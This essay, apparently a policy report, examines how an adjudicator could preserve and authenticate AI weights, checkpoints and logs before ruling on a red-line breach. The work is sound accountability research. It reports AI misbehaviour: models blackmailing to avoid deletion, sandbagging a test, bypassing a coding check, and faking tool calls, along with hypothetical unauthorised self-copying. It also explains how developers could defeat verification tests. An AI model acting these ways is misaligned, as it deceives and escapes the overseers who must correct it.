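# Preservation and freezing orders for AI weights, checkpoints and logs before a breach is decided

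## What would a preservation order in an AI case be for?

A preservation order requires someone to keep specified evidence unaltered until a further decision, so that the evidence still exists when an accusation is ruled on. It comes from an adjudicator, meaning whoever has the power to decide the dispute, whether a court, a regulator, an arbitral panel or an international tribunal. Courts have long issued such orders for paper, and later for email and databases. In a dispute about artificial intelligence, the evidence would mostly be files on a developer's servers: the model itself, copies saved earlier in its training, and records of what it did. Many of those files are changed or deleted in the ordinary course of business, some within a month.

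### The files

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine what it does. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on saving the state of training runs, outlines training as a loop. The model processes a batch of data, the software measures the error and calculates how each weight contributed to it, and a component called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. Training a large model repeats this loop many thousands of times. Each pass produces a new version of the weights, and the developer saves only a few of these versions.

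Each saved version is a checkpoint. To resume training from it, the developer needs the checkpoint to hold the optimizer's running figures as well as the weights. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer's figures as essential for a restart and as the larger part of the file. *TierCheck* counts 2 bytes per parameter (one learned number) for the weights and 14 for a full training snapshot.

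Logs record what people asked a model, what it answered and what actions it took. Training records are the data, code, settings and run histories that show how the developer made it. An investigator can use the weights to test what a model does, but can't read from them who wanted it to do that, or why.

### Red lines, and who would rule on them

A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or use that a treaty, law or agreement forbids anyone to cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society appeal launched in September 2025 with more than 300 prominent signatories, lists mass surveillance and giving an AI system nuclear launch authority as examples of uses. Its examples of behaviours include systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that nobody can shut down immediately if control is lost. Evidence of a forbidden use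 would be mostly in logs, and evidence of a forbidden behaviour mostly in weights and training records.

A breach finding is the final decision on whether someone crossed a red line. A preservation order applies before that decision but after detection, when someone has good grounds for suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The report concentrates on covert violations and leaves enforcement aside.

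No tribunal for AI red lines exists. The *Global Call* asked governments for an agreement by the end of 2026, and its organisers concede that AI has no single global authority. They imagine a treaty, national regulators to license and audit advanced systems, and a technical inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. So far governments have met but not reached an agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold the next in May 2027 (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Talks on AI weapons in November ended with no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Days later Secretary-General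 António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

This section therefore uses an invented case in place of a real one. Suppose a group of states has signed a red-line treaty and set up a panel to hear complaints. The panel receives a credible complaint that a developer trained a one-trillion-parameter model to do something the treaty prohibits, such as copying itself onto other machines without human authorisation. The developer denies it, and the panel expects to need a year to decide. By *TierCheck*'s figures, the weights take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive, and a full training snapshot takes up about 14. The model is in service, its successor is in training, and the developer deletes logs after 30 days.

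### How the evidence disappears in good faith

The logs would be deleted first. OpenAI keeps the monitoring logs of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, for up to 30 days by default, and those logs may include prompts and responses. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* So if a complaint in May concerns something a model did over the API in March, the ordinary logs will probably have been deleted before anyone on the panel reads it.

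Under the zero data retention arrangement described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store a customer's prompts or responses after returning the answer, so there is no log of the content to preserve. Anthropic has since narrowed this arrangement for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, reasoning that some attacks show up only across many requests. It then deletes them automatically unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. OpenAI reserves a right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models when it needs to investigate severe risks, but it first gives those customers written notice, which would alert the suspect if the suspect is the customer.

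Developers delete checkpoints because they are large. A hundred full snapshots of the invented model would fill 1.4 petabytes, and few engineers want to pay to store files they never expect to read, so training software has deletion built in. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer*, part of the code behind a family of open models, saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps by default. It can also save temporary checkpoints in between, which it removes as newer ones arrive. The widely used library described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lets a developer keep only the most recent few checkpoints, or only the single best one by a chosen measure. That last setting is sensible engineering, but it discards the sequence that could show investigators when a behaviour first appeared. In the system described in Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing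 for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*, local storage is temporary by design, so only checkpoints already uploaded elsewhere remain when the job ends.

Further training changes the weights. If the developer in the invented case takes the complaint seriously, it might find the behaviour, train it out of the model and save the result over the old file. That may well be the responsible thing to do for the public, but it would destroy the best evidence in the case.

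A developer can replace a deployed version of a model in seconds. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, publishes a tool, *Checkpoint Engine*, that overwrites the weights of its running trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, across thousands of processors in about 20 seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports cutting a weight transfer for the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2. These tools overwrite the working copy in memory, so the old version survives if somebody saved it to a file. They were built for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the developer repeatedly sends new weights to the running model, and many of the intermediate versions may never be saved to disk.

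Finally, a model's weights could be lost when its developer retires it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company has to retire old models because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. But a retired model need not be deleted. In the same document, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no other AI lab go as far.

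Anthropic made this promise for the sake of users, research, safety and possibly the models' own welfare, and it has gaps as a safeguard for evidence. It covers weights but not intermediate checkpoints or users' logs. It would not cover a model that a developer trained in secret and shelved, and a company can revise a voluntary promise. But Anthropic also called it a small and low-cost step, which is useful to know if a developer objects that keeping one set of weights for a year is too great a burden.

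### How it disappears in bad faith

Anyone who wants to hide a breach can use the same controls. On Anthropic's enterprise plans, an administrator can shorten the period for which the system keeps conversations. Conversations older than the new limit become due for permanent deletion as soon as the administrator saves the setting, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the short delay before the daily clean-up to reverse the change. A developer could also take other steps, most of which would look like routine maintenance afterwards: lower the number of checkpoints its software retains, run one more round of training to suppress the behaviour, move the incriminating traffic to an account with zero retention, or give investigators a different model.

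US Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), as described by Subject to Inquiry, a blog of the law firm McGuireWoods, applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept, because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot replace it. The court may then order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm to the other side. The court may go further only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. In that case it may dismiss the case, enter judgment by default, or instruct the jury to draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing material would have hurt the party that lost it. Intent is hard to prove when the deletion ran on a schedule set up years earlier for privacy or cost reasons.

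A preservation order makes it easier to judge whether letting a deletion schedule run was innocent, because it sets a date after which doing so is disobedience, even if it may have been innocent before. The order would also be consistent with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own terms, which exempt from deletion anything the law requires them to keep. A New York federal court has already ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

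### Four things an order might do

People speak loosely of "freezing" a model, and the word runs together four different commands:

1. Keep a copy. The developer, or someone else, makes a complete copy of the specified files and holds it until the adjudicator decides.
2. Do not change the original. The developer may not retrain it, overwrite it or delete it.
3. Do not transfer it. The developer may not sell or publish the weights, or send them out of reach.
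4. Do not use it. Nobody may run the model.

Seizing a physical object tends to serve several purposes at once. When police impound a lorry, they preserve it, stop the owner from respraying or selling it, and stop anyone from driving it. Weights are different because copying them leaves the original in place and still working.

Copying a model's weights while it runs is routine engineering. Answering questions does not ordinarily alter a deployed model's weights, and *Checkpoint Engine* has a mode in which running machines copy their weights to new machines while still serving requests. Training does change the weights, but *DataStates-LLM* notes that they and the optimizer figures stay fixed while the software processes a batch and calculates the corrections, so a program can copy them in that interval. For a model of 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts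 the interruption at 30 to 60 seconds with the simplest method of saving and at under a second with a background copy. Even if the longer pause grew in proportion to model size, the invented model's training run would lose about a quarter of an hour at worst. Sending 14 terabytes to a custodian elsewhere would take longer, but the model could run throughout.

Once a good copy is safe, a ban on changing the original loses much of its purpose, because retraining doesn't affect the stored copy. The ban still matters until someone has checked the copy. For logs and old checkpoints, an order to stop deletion is the natural first step, since it takes effect before anyone has had time to copy them. A ban on transfer serves a different purpose, because nobody can recall weights that a developer has published, and a developer who moves the only complete set of files to a country outside the treaty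 may put them beyond the panel's power.

A ban on using a model is a different and heavier measure than the orders on evidence and custody discussed here, because it takes a product away from everyone who relies on it on the basis of an accusation. Only the danger of letting the model run can justify a ban, since a copy is enough to preserve the evidence. An adjudicator who wants a ban should have to argue for it openly. In the invented case, the panel could order copies on the first day and leave the model in service for the whole year, unless someone persuaded the panel that the model was too dangerous to run.

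### Where the power could come from

A treaty panel would have to borrow from orders that other bodies already use, because it would have no tribunal of its own as a model. The mildest is the litigation hold, a party's duty to stop routine deletion once it can reasonably expect a legal dispute. Under an imaging order, someone makes and holds a complete copy of digital storage, and the adjudicator decides later who may look at it. A search order, which English lawyers long called an Anton Piller order, requires a party to let named people in to find and secure evidence. All three serve the first of the four commands. The freezing order, formerly the Mareva injunction, stops a party from moving or disposing of assets before judgment, so it most closely matches the ban on transfer. Regulators have their own retention powers, and international courts can issue provisional measures, which are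 binding interim orders made before they decide a case.

All of these were developed for something other than a trained model, and scholars disagree about how well existing procedure can be adapted. The Regulatory Review's *The Procedural Frontier of AI Litigation* describes both views. Some scholars think courts can adapt the rules they have, while others fear that analogue-era doctrines will distort evidence from systems that are opaque and keep changing. The second group worries mainly about whether a record is authentic and what it proves. Those concerns weigh less against preservation, since a court can order a company to keep a file long before anyone agrees on how to interpret it.

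## Which records would have to be kept?

Whichever of these powers the panel borrowed, its order would have to name the files to be kept. An order to keep "the model" would cover only one of many items, and perhaps not the one that decides the case. The complaint alleges that the model copies itself and that the developer trained it to do so. Investigators could test the first claim with the weights and logs, but they would need the records of how the developer made the model to test the second.

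*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a starting point, because it covers what someone would need to explain why an agent caused harm. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision. The paper sorts the possible causes into faults in how the developer built the system, conditions at the time (such as a malicious web page) and errors in how the agent handled its task. Five kinds of record are relevant to all three: the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, the times and identifiers attached to the logs, the system's settings, and access to the model itself.

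The table extends their list to the invented case. It gives training records more space than an ordinary incident report would, because the panel has to decide what both the developer and the model did.

| Record | Question it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Deployed weights | Can the model do what the complaint alleges, and how often does it do it? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When in training did the behaviour first appear? |
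| Optimizer state | If someone resumed training from that point, would the behaviour appear again? |
| Training data and code | Did the developer teach the behaviour directly, or could the model have picked it up by accident? |
| Reward signals (the scores that steer reinforcement learning) and test environments (the simulated tasks in which the model earned them) | Did the model score better when it copied itself? |
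| System prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation) | Did someone tell the model to do it? |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Was there a safeguard, and did someone switch it off? |
| Tool connections and permissions | Could the model reach other machines, and on whose authority? |
| Sampling settings | How large a part did chance play in the output? |
| Inference software (the programs that run the finished model) and a record of the hardware | Can investigators run the model as it ran then? |
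| Logs | What did people ask, and what did the model answer? |
| Agent action records | What did the agent do, on which machines and in what order? |
| Compute records | Did the developer's machines carry out a training run that it has not disclosed? |
| Internal evaluations | Did the developer know, and since when? |

A system prompt is a small text file and one of the easiest records to lose, because someone can edit it in a minute and few people would think of the old version as evidence. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues cite the case as an example of a fault outside the weights. An investigator who tested Grok's weights without that prompt would probably have found nothing wrong.

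In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. The company suspected that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. An outsider with the final weights could have confirmed the flattery, but would have needed a log of what OpenAI altered to separate the effects of the changes and, ideally, versions of the model from before and after each one.

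### Why the weights might not reproduce the incident

If the panel's experts load the preserved weights and enter the prompt quoted in the complaint, and the model does nothing unusual, that would be weak evidence that no breach occurred, though the developer would present it as proof.

The experts may have left out the instructions, documents and tools the model was given, which are also part of the system. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about how to investigate a model's motives, cites an experiment in which models facing deletion sometimes blackmailed people. The rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% when the researchers removed one instruction from the prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its goals. If one instruction can change a model's behavior that much, testing the model without its original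 instructions, documents and tools means testing a different system.

An agent's run is harder to replay because its surroundings change as it works. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent's state determines what the model writes, software turns that text into an action, the outside world returns a result, and the result becomes part of the next state. If a web page has changed since the original run, it will return a different result, and the replay will follow a different path from then on. Investigators can avoid this by using recorded tool results instead of calling the live service, but only if someone recorded them.

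An order should also cover the sampling settings and any stored seed, the number that starts the random sequence, because a language model's output usually depends partly on chance. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal write the result, in simplified notation, as Y = D(P(S), R), where S is the agent's state, P the probabilities that the model computes from it, D the rule for choosing tokens, and R the state of the random-number generator. If all of these are fixed, along with the weights and the numerical environment, the output must be the same.

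Rerunning a model with exactly the same settings may still produce different text because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) made four models always choose the most probable token, to remove chance, and ran the same questions on 12 arrangements of hardware. The arrangements used one of two types of GPU (the processors that run most AI models), in groups of two or four, handling 8, 16 or 32 questions at a time. With the common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the arrangements, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens.

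*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives an example of how two runs of a model can diverge. On one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead and the two answers differed from that point. In the paper's experiments, reasoning models diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

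On a commercial service, an answer can also depend on conditions that no investigator could recreate from the prompt alone. An analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), found that identical requests get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies. The server groups incoming requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects the arithmetic. The answer in the complaint may therefore have depended on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Updates matter too, because *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and software libraries among the things that can change the numbers, even with a fixed seed.

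Engineers can now remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines whose results do not depend on batch size, though they reportedly reduce the speed of the main calculations by about 20% and their results still differ between types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation* presents ReproFuse, a system that gives identical results across GPU types by using only arithmetic operations that every chip performs the same way. Yuan and colleagues got almost the same effect by computing in 32-bit precision. These methods make new runs agree with one another, but they can't recover what happened in March if the developer was using ordinary software at the time.

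The panel should therefore ask for tests that estimate how often the model copies itself under the original conditions, rather than an exact replay of the incident. If the model copies itself in 2% of runs under those conditions, the chance of seeing no copying in 50 independent runs is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. In 200 runs it falls below 2%. A few tests without copying would not clear anyone, but a few hundred tests could provide considerable evidence, even if no run matched the logged incident word for word. The original prompts, tools and software versions matter much more for estimating this rate than the exact seed.

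### Why the logs might not explain it

A complete log could prove that the model copied itself in March but might not show why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it does harm without realising. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, the model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test, often because it had interpreted a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to underperform.

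Investigators reach such conclusions by changing one detail, running the model again and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In the post's example, Kimi K2 Thinking got around a required check in 13% of runs of a coding task instead of fixing the errors the check had found. The investigators guessed that the model was avoiding work, and the results supported this, since it got around the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. This kind of test can't be run on a log alone, because it requires a working model, the full record of messages and a snapshot of the file system. According to the post, the messages and the snapshot are the minimum to keep, and even they may not be enough if the agent used live outside services.

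Whether the panel needs to know why the model copied itself depends on how the red line is worded. If the treaty forbids operating a model that copies itself, the log may be enough to decide whether there was a breach. If it forbids training a model to do so, as in the invented case, the dispute is about what caused the copying, and the reward signals and internal evaluations become the most important records in the table.

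An ordinary chat log also leaves out much of what an agent does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to set out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list includes the full context (everything the model could read at each step), every read from and write to the agent's memory, the tools it had available and those it used, and whose identity and permissions it acted under. It also includes messages between agents and the versions of the protocols that carried them. If the allegation is unauthorised copying, the permissions record could be decisive, because it would show whether a person had granted the access.

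Manipulated context may be gone once an incident is over, so Pustozerova and colleagues want developers to store it in a tamper-evident form. They also doubt that the six-month minimum for keeping logs under EU law is long enough, since an attacker can introduce a compromise gradually over a longer period. They consider it an open question how much activity before and after an incident a developer should record. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period when an investigation begins, much as a preservation order would.

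METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. Most transcripts lacked some activity, individual actions had no timestamps, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

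### What storage would cost

A developer could object that all this is too much to keep. The table below prices the main items at $20 per terabyte per month for ordinary online storage and $1 for the slowest archive storage, where retrieving a file can take hours. These are round figures close to what large cloud companies have charged in recent years. The chatbot rows assume a billion exchanges a day, each with 4 kilobytes of text, or roughly 700 words.

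| Material | Size | Online, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the invented model | 2 TB | $480 | $24 |
| One full training snapshot | 14 TB | $3,360 | $168 |
| 200 checkpoints, weights only | 400 TB | $96,000 | $4,800 |
| 200 full training snapshots | 2,800 TB (2.8 PB) | $672,000 | $33,600 |
| Chatbot text, 30 days | 120 TB | $28,800 | $1,440 |
| Chatbot text, one year | 1,460 TB | $350,400 | $17,520 |

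These figures exclude the cost of moving the data, securing it and paying staff to manage it, so the total could be several times higher. Even so, cost is not a serious objection to keeping one set of weights. It is a more reasonable objection to keeping 200 full snapshots, although storing them would still cost little compared with the hardware needed to train a trillion-parameter model.

The panel could also ask for less. Investigators would need only the weights from each checkpoint to answer most questions about when a behaviour appeared. They would test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. If the behaviour persisted once it had appeared, at most eight tests would find where it began among 200 checkpoints. They would need the optimizer state only to resume training from a checkpoint. If the developer kept every tenth checkpoint in full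 and only the weights of the rest, the total would be 640 terabytes and cost about $154,000 a year to store online. Investigators could still restart the run from shortly before any point of interest.

An agent's logs can be much longer than a chatbot's. METR says the transcripts in its investigation were often many millions of tokens long. At 5 million tokens and about 4 bytes per token, one transcript is 20 megabytes, as much text as 5,000 of the assumed chatbot exchanges. All 1,300 transcripts would still come to only about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, though snapshots of the agents' file systems could take up far more. An order limited to one incident is therefore cheap, while an order covering every user of a chatbot is fairly expensive and also keeps the conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

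Anthropic's voluntary promise to preserve weights fits these figures, but its scope is partly uncertain because it extends to models in "significant internal use" and Anthropic sets no threshold for "significant". In the invented case, such a promise would cover the model in service, but would cover the successor only once the developer released it or put it to significant internal use. Anthropic also promises to keep a report on each retired model, including a record of an interview in which staff ask the model about its development and use. A panel might find the staff's analysis helpful, but it would be unwise to rely on a model's own account of how its developer trained it.

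The promise does not mention inference software. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, which would require some working software, though not necessarily the version in use at the time of an incident. It kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it, but as an exception, and The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports no similar commitment for future models. Mowshowitz raised the problem that the promise ends if the company does, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights. An order would need the same provision, because a developer under investigation may well go bankrupt.

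Developers that publish a model's weights lose control of the copies, so the weights are likely to survive whatever the developer does, but developers rarely publish the optimizer state or the logs with them. In the METR case, OpenAI encrypted the model, which suggests that OpenAI kept it, but METR does not say how long OpenAI will keep it.

### What to secure first

Within hours, the developer should stop every automatic deletion that could remove records relevant to the case. If it deletes logs after 30 days, the panel loses the oldest remaining day of logs with each day of delay. Telling employees not to delete anything may not help, according to K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026), because the company's or a vendor's settings can keep overwriting the records. The order should therefore name the settings to change and the people who can change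 them.

On the same first day, the developer should copy the deployed weights and everything small and easily edited: system prompts, filters, tool permissions, sampling settings and software versions. Staff should hash each file as they copy it. They should also take a snapshot of the memory and file system of any agent involved in the incident before it does more work. For the successor in training, the developer should turn off automatic deletion of old checkpoints and save one full snapshot. For customers with zero retention, the panel would have to decide separately whether to make the developer start recording.

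Training data, code, reward signals, test environments, evaluations and compute records can be copied later, within weeks, because they are bulky or scattered across teams and the parties will want to argue about which are relevant. The ban on deleting them should still start on the first day. The panel could use those weeks to choose which older checkpoints to keep in full.

The developer need not preserve anything else. It does not have to save the weights after every training step, keep the optimizer state for every checkpoint, or hold duplicate copies across its servers. It need not set aside the original GPUs if it has recorded their type, number and software, because exact replay is unlikely even with the same GPUs. Models unrelated to the complaint can stay on their normal deletion schedule. So can the logs of users whose conversations could not bear on the complaint, once there is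 a reliable way to identify those logs.

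## How could anyone tell that a preserved copy is genuine?

Under the order in the invented case, the developer gives a custodian 2 terabytes of numbers that nobody can check by eye. The developer could substitute a different or retrained model, or hand over 180 of its 200 checkpoints and leave out the 20 it saved while the behaviour was appearing. A large developer keeps many versions of a model under similar names, so it could also hand over the wrong files by mistake, which would look much the same.

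### Hash commitments

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For a file containing only the word "hello", the hash begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, it begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a trillion would alter the hash just as thoroughly.

A panel could use this in three steps:

1. The developer's staff copy the weights and compute the hash of the copy, ideally while the panel's expert watches.
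2. They lodge the 64 characters with a third party, which records the date and time. This is the commitment.
3. A year later, an expert computes the hash of the stored copy and compares it with the lodged one.

If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the commitment. The third party never needs to see the weights, because nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. At half a gigabyte per second, hashing 2 terabytes takes a little over an hour. This check assumes that nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. A match would be weaker evidence if the flaws in current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect the hash function.

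The developer can cover all its checkpoints with a single commitment. It hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. To prove later that one checkpoint belongs to a tree of 200, the developer supplies that checkpoint and about eight hashes, without disclosing the other 199 files.

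A matching hash does not show that the developer hashed the right file. If the developer hashed a clean substitute on the first day, the substitute will always match. A match also does not show that the set is complete, since a hash tree of 180 checkpoints is as valid as one of 200. To find the gap, the panel would have to compare the list with other records, such as the run history or the setting for how often the software saved checkpoints. A mismatch can be innocent, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. The developer should therefore hand over the original files, byte for byte.

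### Matching the weights to the logs

One way to detect a substituted copy is to test whether the preserved weights would have given the answers in the logs. Rounding differences usually prevent an exact replay, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that tolerates them. An expert runs the logged prompt and answer through the preserved weights in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again, and calculates which token the weights would have chosen at each position.

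Most serving software picks the token with the highest value of ℓ + T × g, where ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature (which controls how much chance affects the choice) and g is random noise generated from the seed. The same seed produces the same noise, so only the model's scores can differ. The gap is the amount by which the logged token's value falls short of the highest value in the expert's calculation, and it is zero if the logged token comes top. The expert averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for runs known to be genuine.

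Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models of up to 30 billion parameters. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they ran a version of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the test distinguished it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The test was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. In that case, it could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for the largest model, although a statistic that gave more weight to rare large gaps helped.

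The test works only if someone logged the seed and the sampling settings. Without the seed, an expert can still measure how probable the logged text is under the preserved weights, but detecting changes such as compression this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as much text. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a provider can defeat this method by adjusting the temperature of an altered model until the averages agree.

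None of these experiments involved a model retrained to drop one behaviour. Such a model might answer most questions exactly as before, so the panel should choose transcripts close to the alleged copying, where the two versions are most likely to differ.

The panel also has to trust the logs. A developer that controls both the logs and the weights could use a substitute model to generate new logs. Customers' own records of the answers they received are harder to forge. The panel could also make a record on the first day by sending prompts to the live model at temperature zero, which removes the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to spot-check companies serving an open model. The record would tie the copy to the model in service that day, though not necessarily to the one in service in March.

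Providers can make stronger evidence by saving activation fingerprints, which are compressed records of the model's internal calculations, as the model writes. Karvonen and colleagues used them to detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with a model, so a provider could write a false answer by hand and compute a valid fingerprint for it.

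Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, would give the strongest guarantee. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer would take about a month.

The seed-based test is the closest of these checks to practical use, since its developers released a version for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Nobody has yet shown how well the test works on a trillion-parameter model.

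### Snapshots taken by the chips

A match with the logs would help identify the model but would not show how the developer trained it. Much of the later work on that question builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to check each other's training runs.

In Shavit's scheme, the firmware (built-in control software) of each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments, copies the weights in its memory and computes their hash. The timing is random because a developer who could predict it could load false weights just beforehand. The firmware stores the hash where the developer cannot alter it, or signs it and sends it to a trusted server. The developer keeps the copied weights and a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints). Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and require the developer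 to produce the matching weights and a transcript of training that results in them.

A large model is spread across many chips, so each snapshot holds only a fragment of it. Shavit argues that a fragment is enough, because a different training run would almost never arrive at the same millions of numbers. Smaller runs require more inspections because they occupy fewer chips. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average and a 90% chance of detection. For a developer with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year for a projected one-trillion-parameter model and about 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3's.

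This requires suitable chips, approved firmware and a register of who owns each chip before training begins. Shavit conceded that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that the firmware would have trouble distinguishing AI training from other heavy computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put on-chip weight logging one to five years away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, still listed unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers among its drawbacks, and warned that insecure chips might need replacing. A panel dealing with a complaint today is therefore unlikely to find such snapshots.

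### Testing the training history

A developer could also invent a transcript. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. Their own procedure begins before training, when the developer computes a seed from the data:

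s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, each d is one training example, r is a random number that the developer picks, and ∘ means joining end to end. The seed fixes both the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example completely changes the order, so the developer can't later swap in an innocent dataset and claim that it produced the same checkpoints.

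The verifier then looks for traces of that order in the checkpoints, since a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues define a checkpoint's memorisation of an example d as its average error on held-out examples minus its error on d. Memorisation should peak at the checkpoint saved just after the developer says it used d, and it did in their experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When they spliced two training runs together and presented them as one, memorisation of earlier data ended abruptly at the splice. Testing 1% of the data this way took about 1.3% of the computing used for training.

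The memorisation test cannot find data that the developer never declared, since the verifier does not know what to look for. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their whole procedure would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places, or a small direct edit to the weights. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tampered with the fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) of a 4-billion-parameter model to change selected answers. They succeeded for 86% of those answers while still passing a version of the memorisation test.

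Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap for the invented case, because it is an obvious way to teach an agent to copy itself. Its training data come from the model's own attempts, so the developer cannot commit to them in advance, and the procedure of Choi and colleagues does not apply.

The most direct check on a transcript is to repeat part of the training. An expert loads a checkpoint, feeds in the recorded data for a short stretch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error as

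e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the starting weights, w′ the end weights that the developer claims, and ŵ the end weights that the expert obtains. Honest training gives a small error because of rounding. If the developer skipped the stretch and submitted the same weights as both start and end, the error is 1.

The expert does not have to repeat the whole training run. In *SciCheck*, the trainer submits a Merkle root for every pass through the data, and the verifier picks segments at random to check. If a share s of the run is fake, the chance that k random segments all fall outside the fake part is at most (1 − s)ᵏ. If a tenth of the run is fake, checking 10 segments would miss it up to 35% of the time, and checking 29 would miss it less than 5% of the time. The full system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. The trainer must commit to the whole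 run before learning which segments the verifier has chosen, because otherwise it could fake the work after the last chosen segment without being caught.

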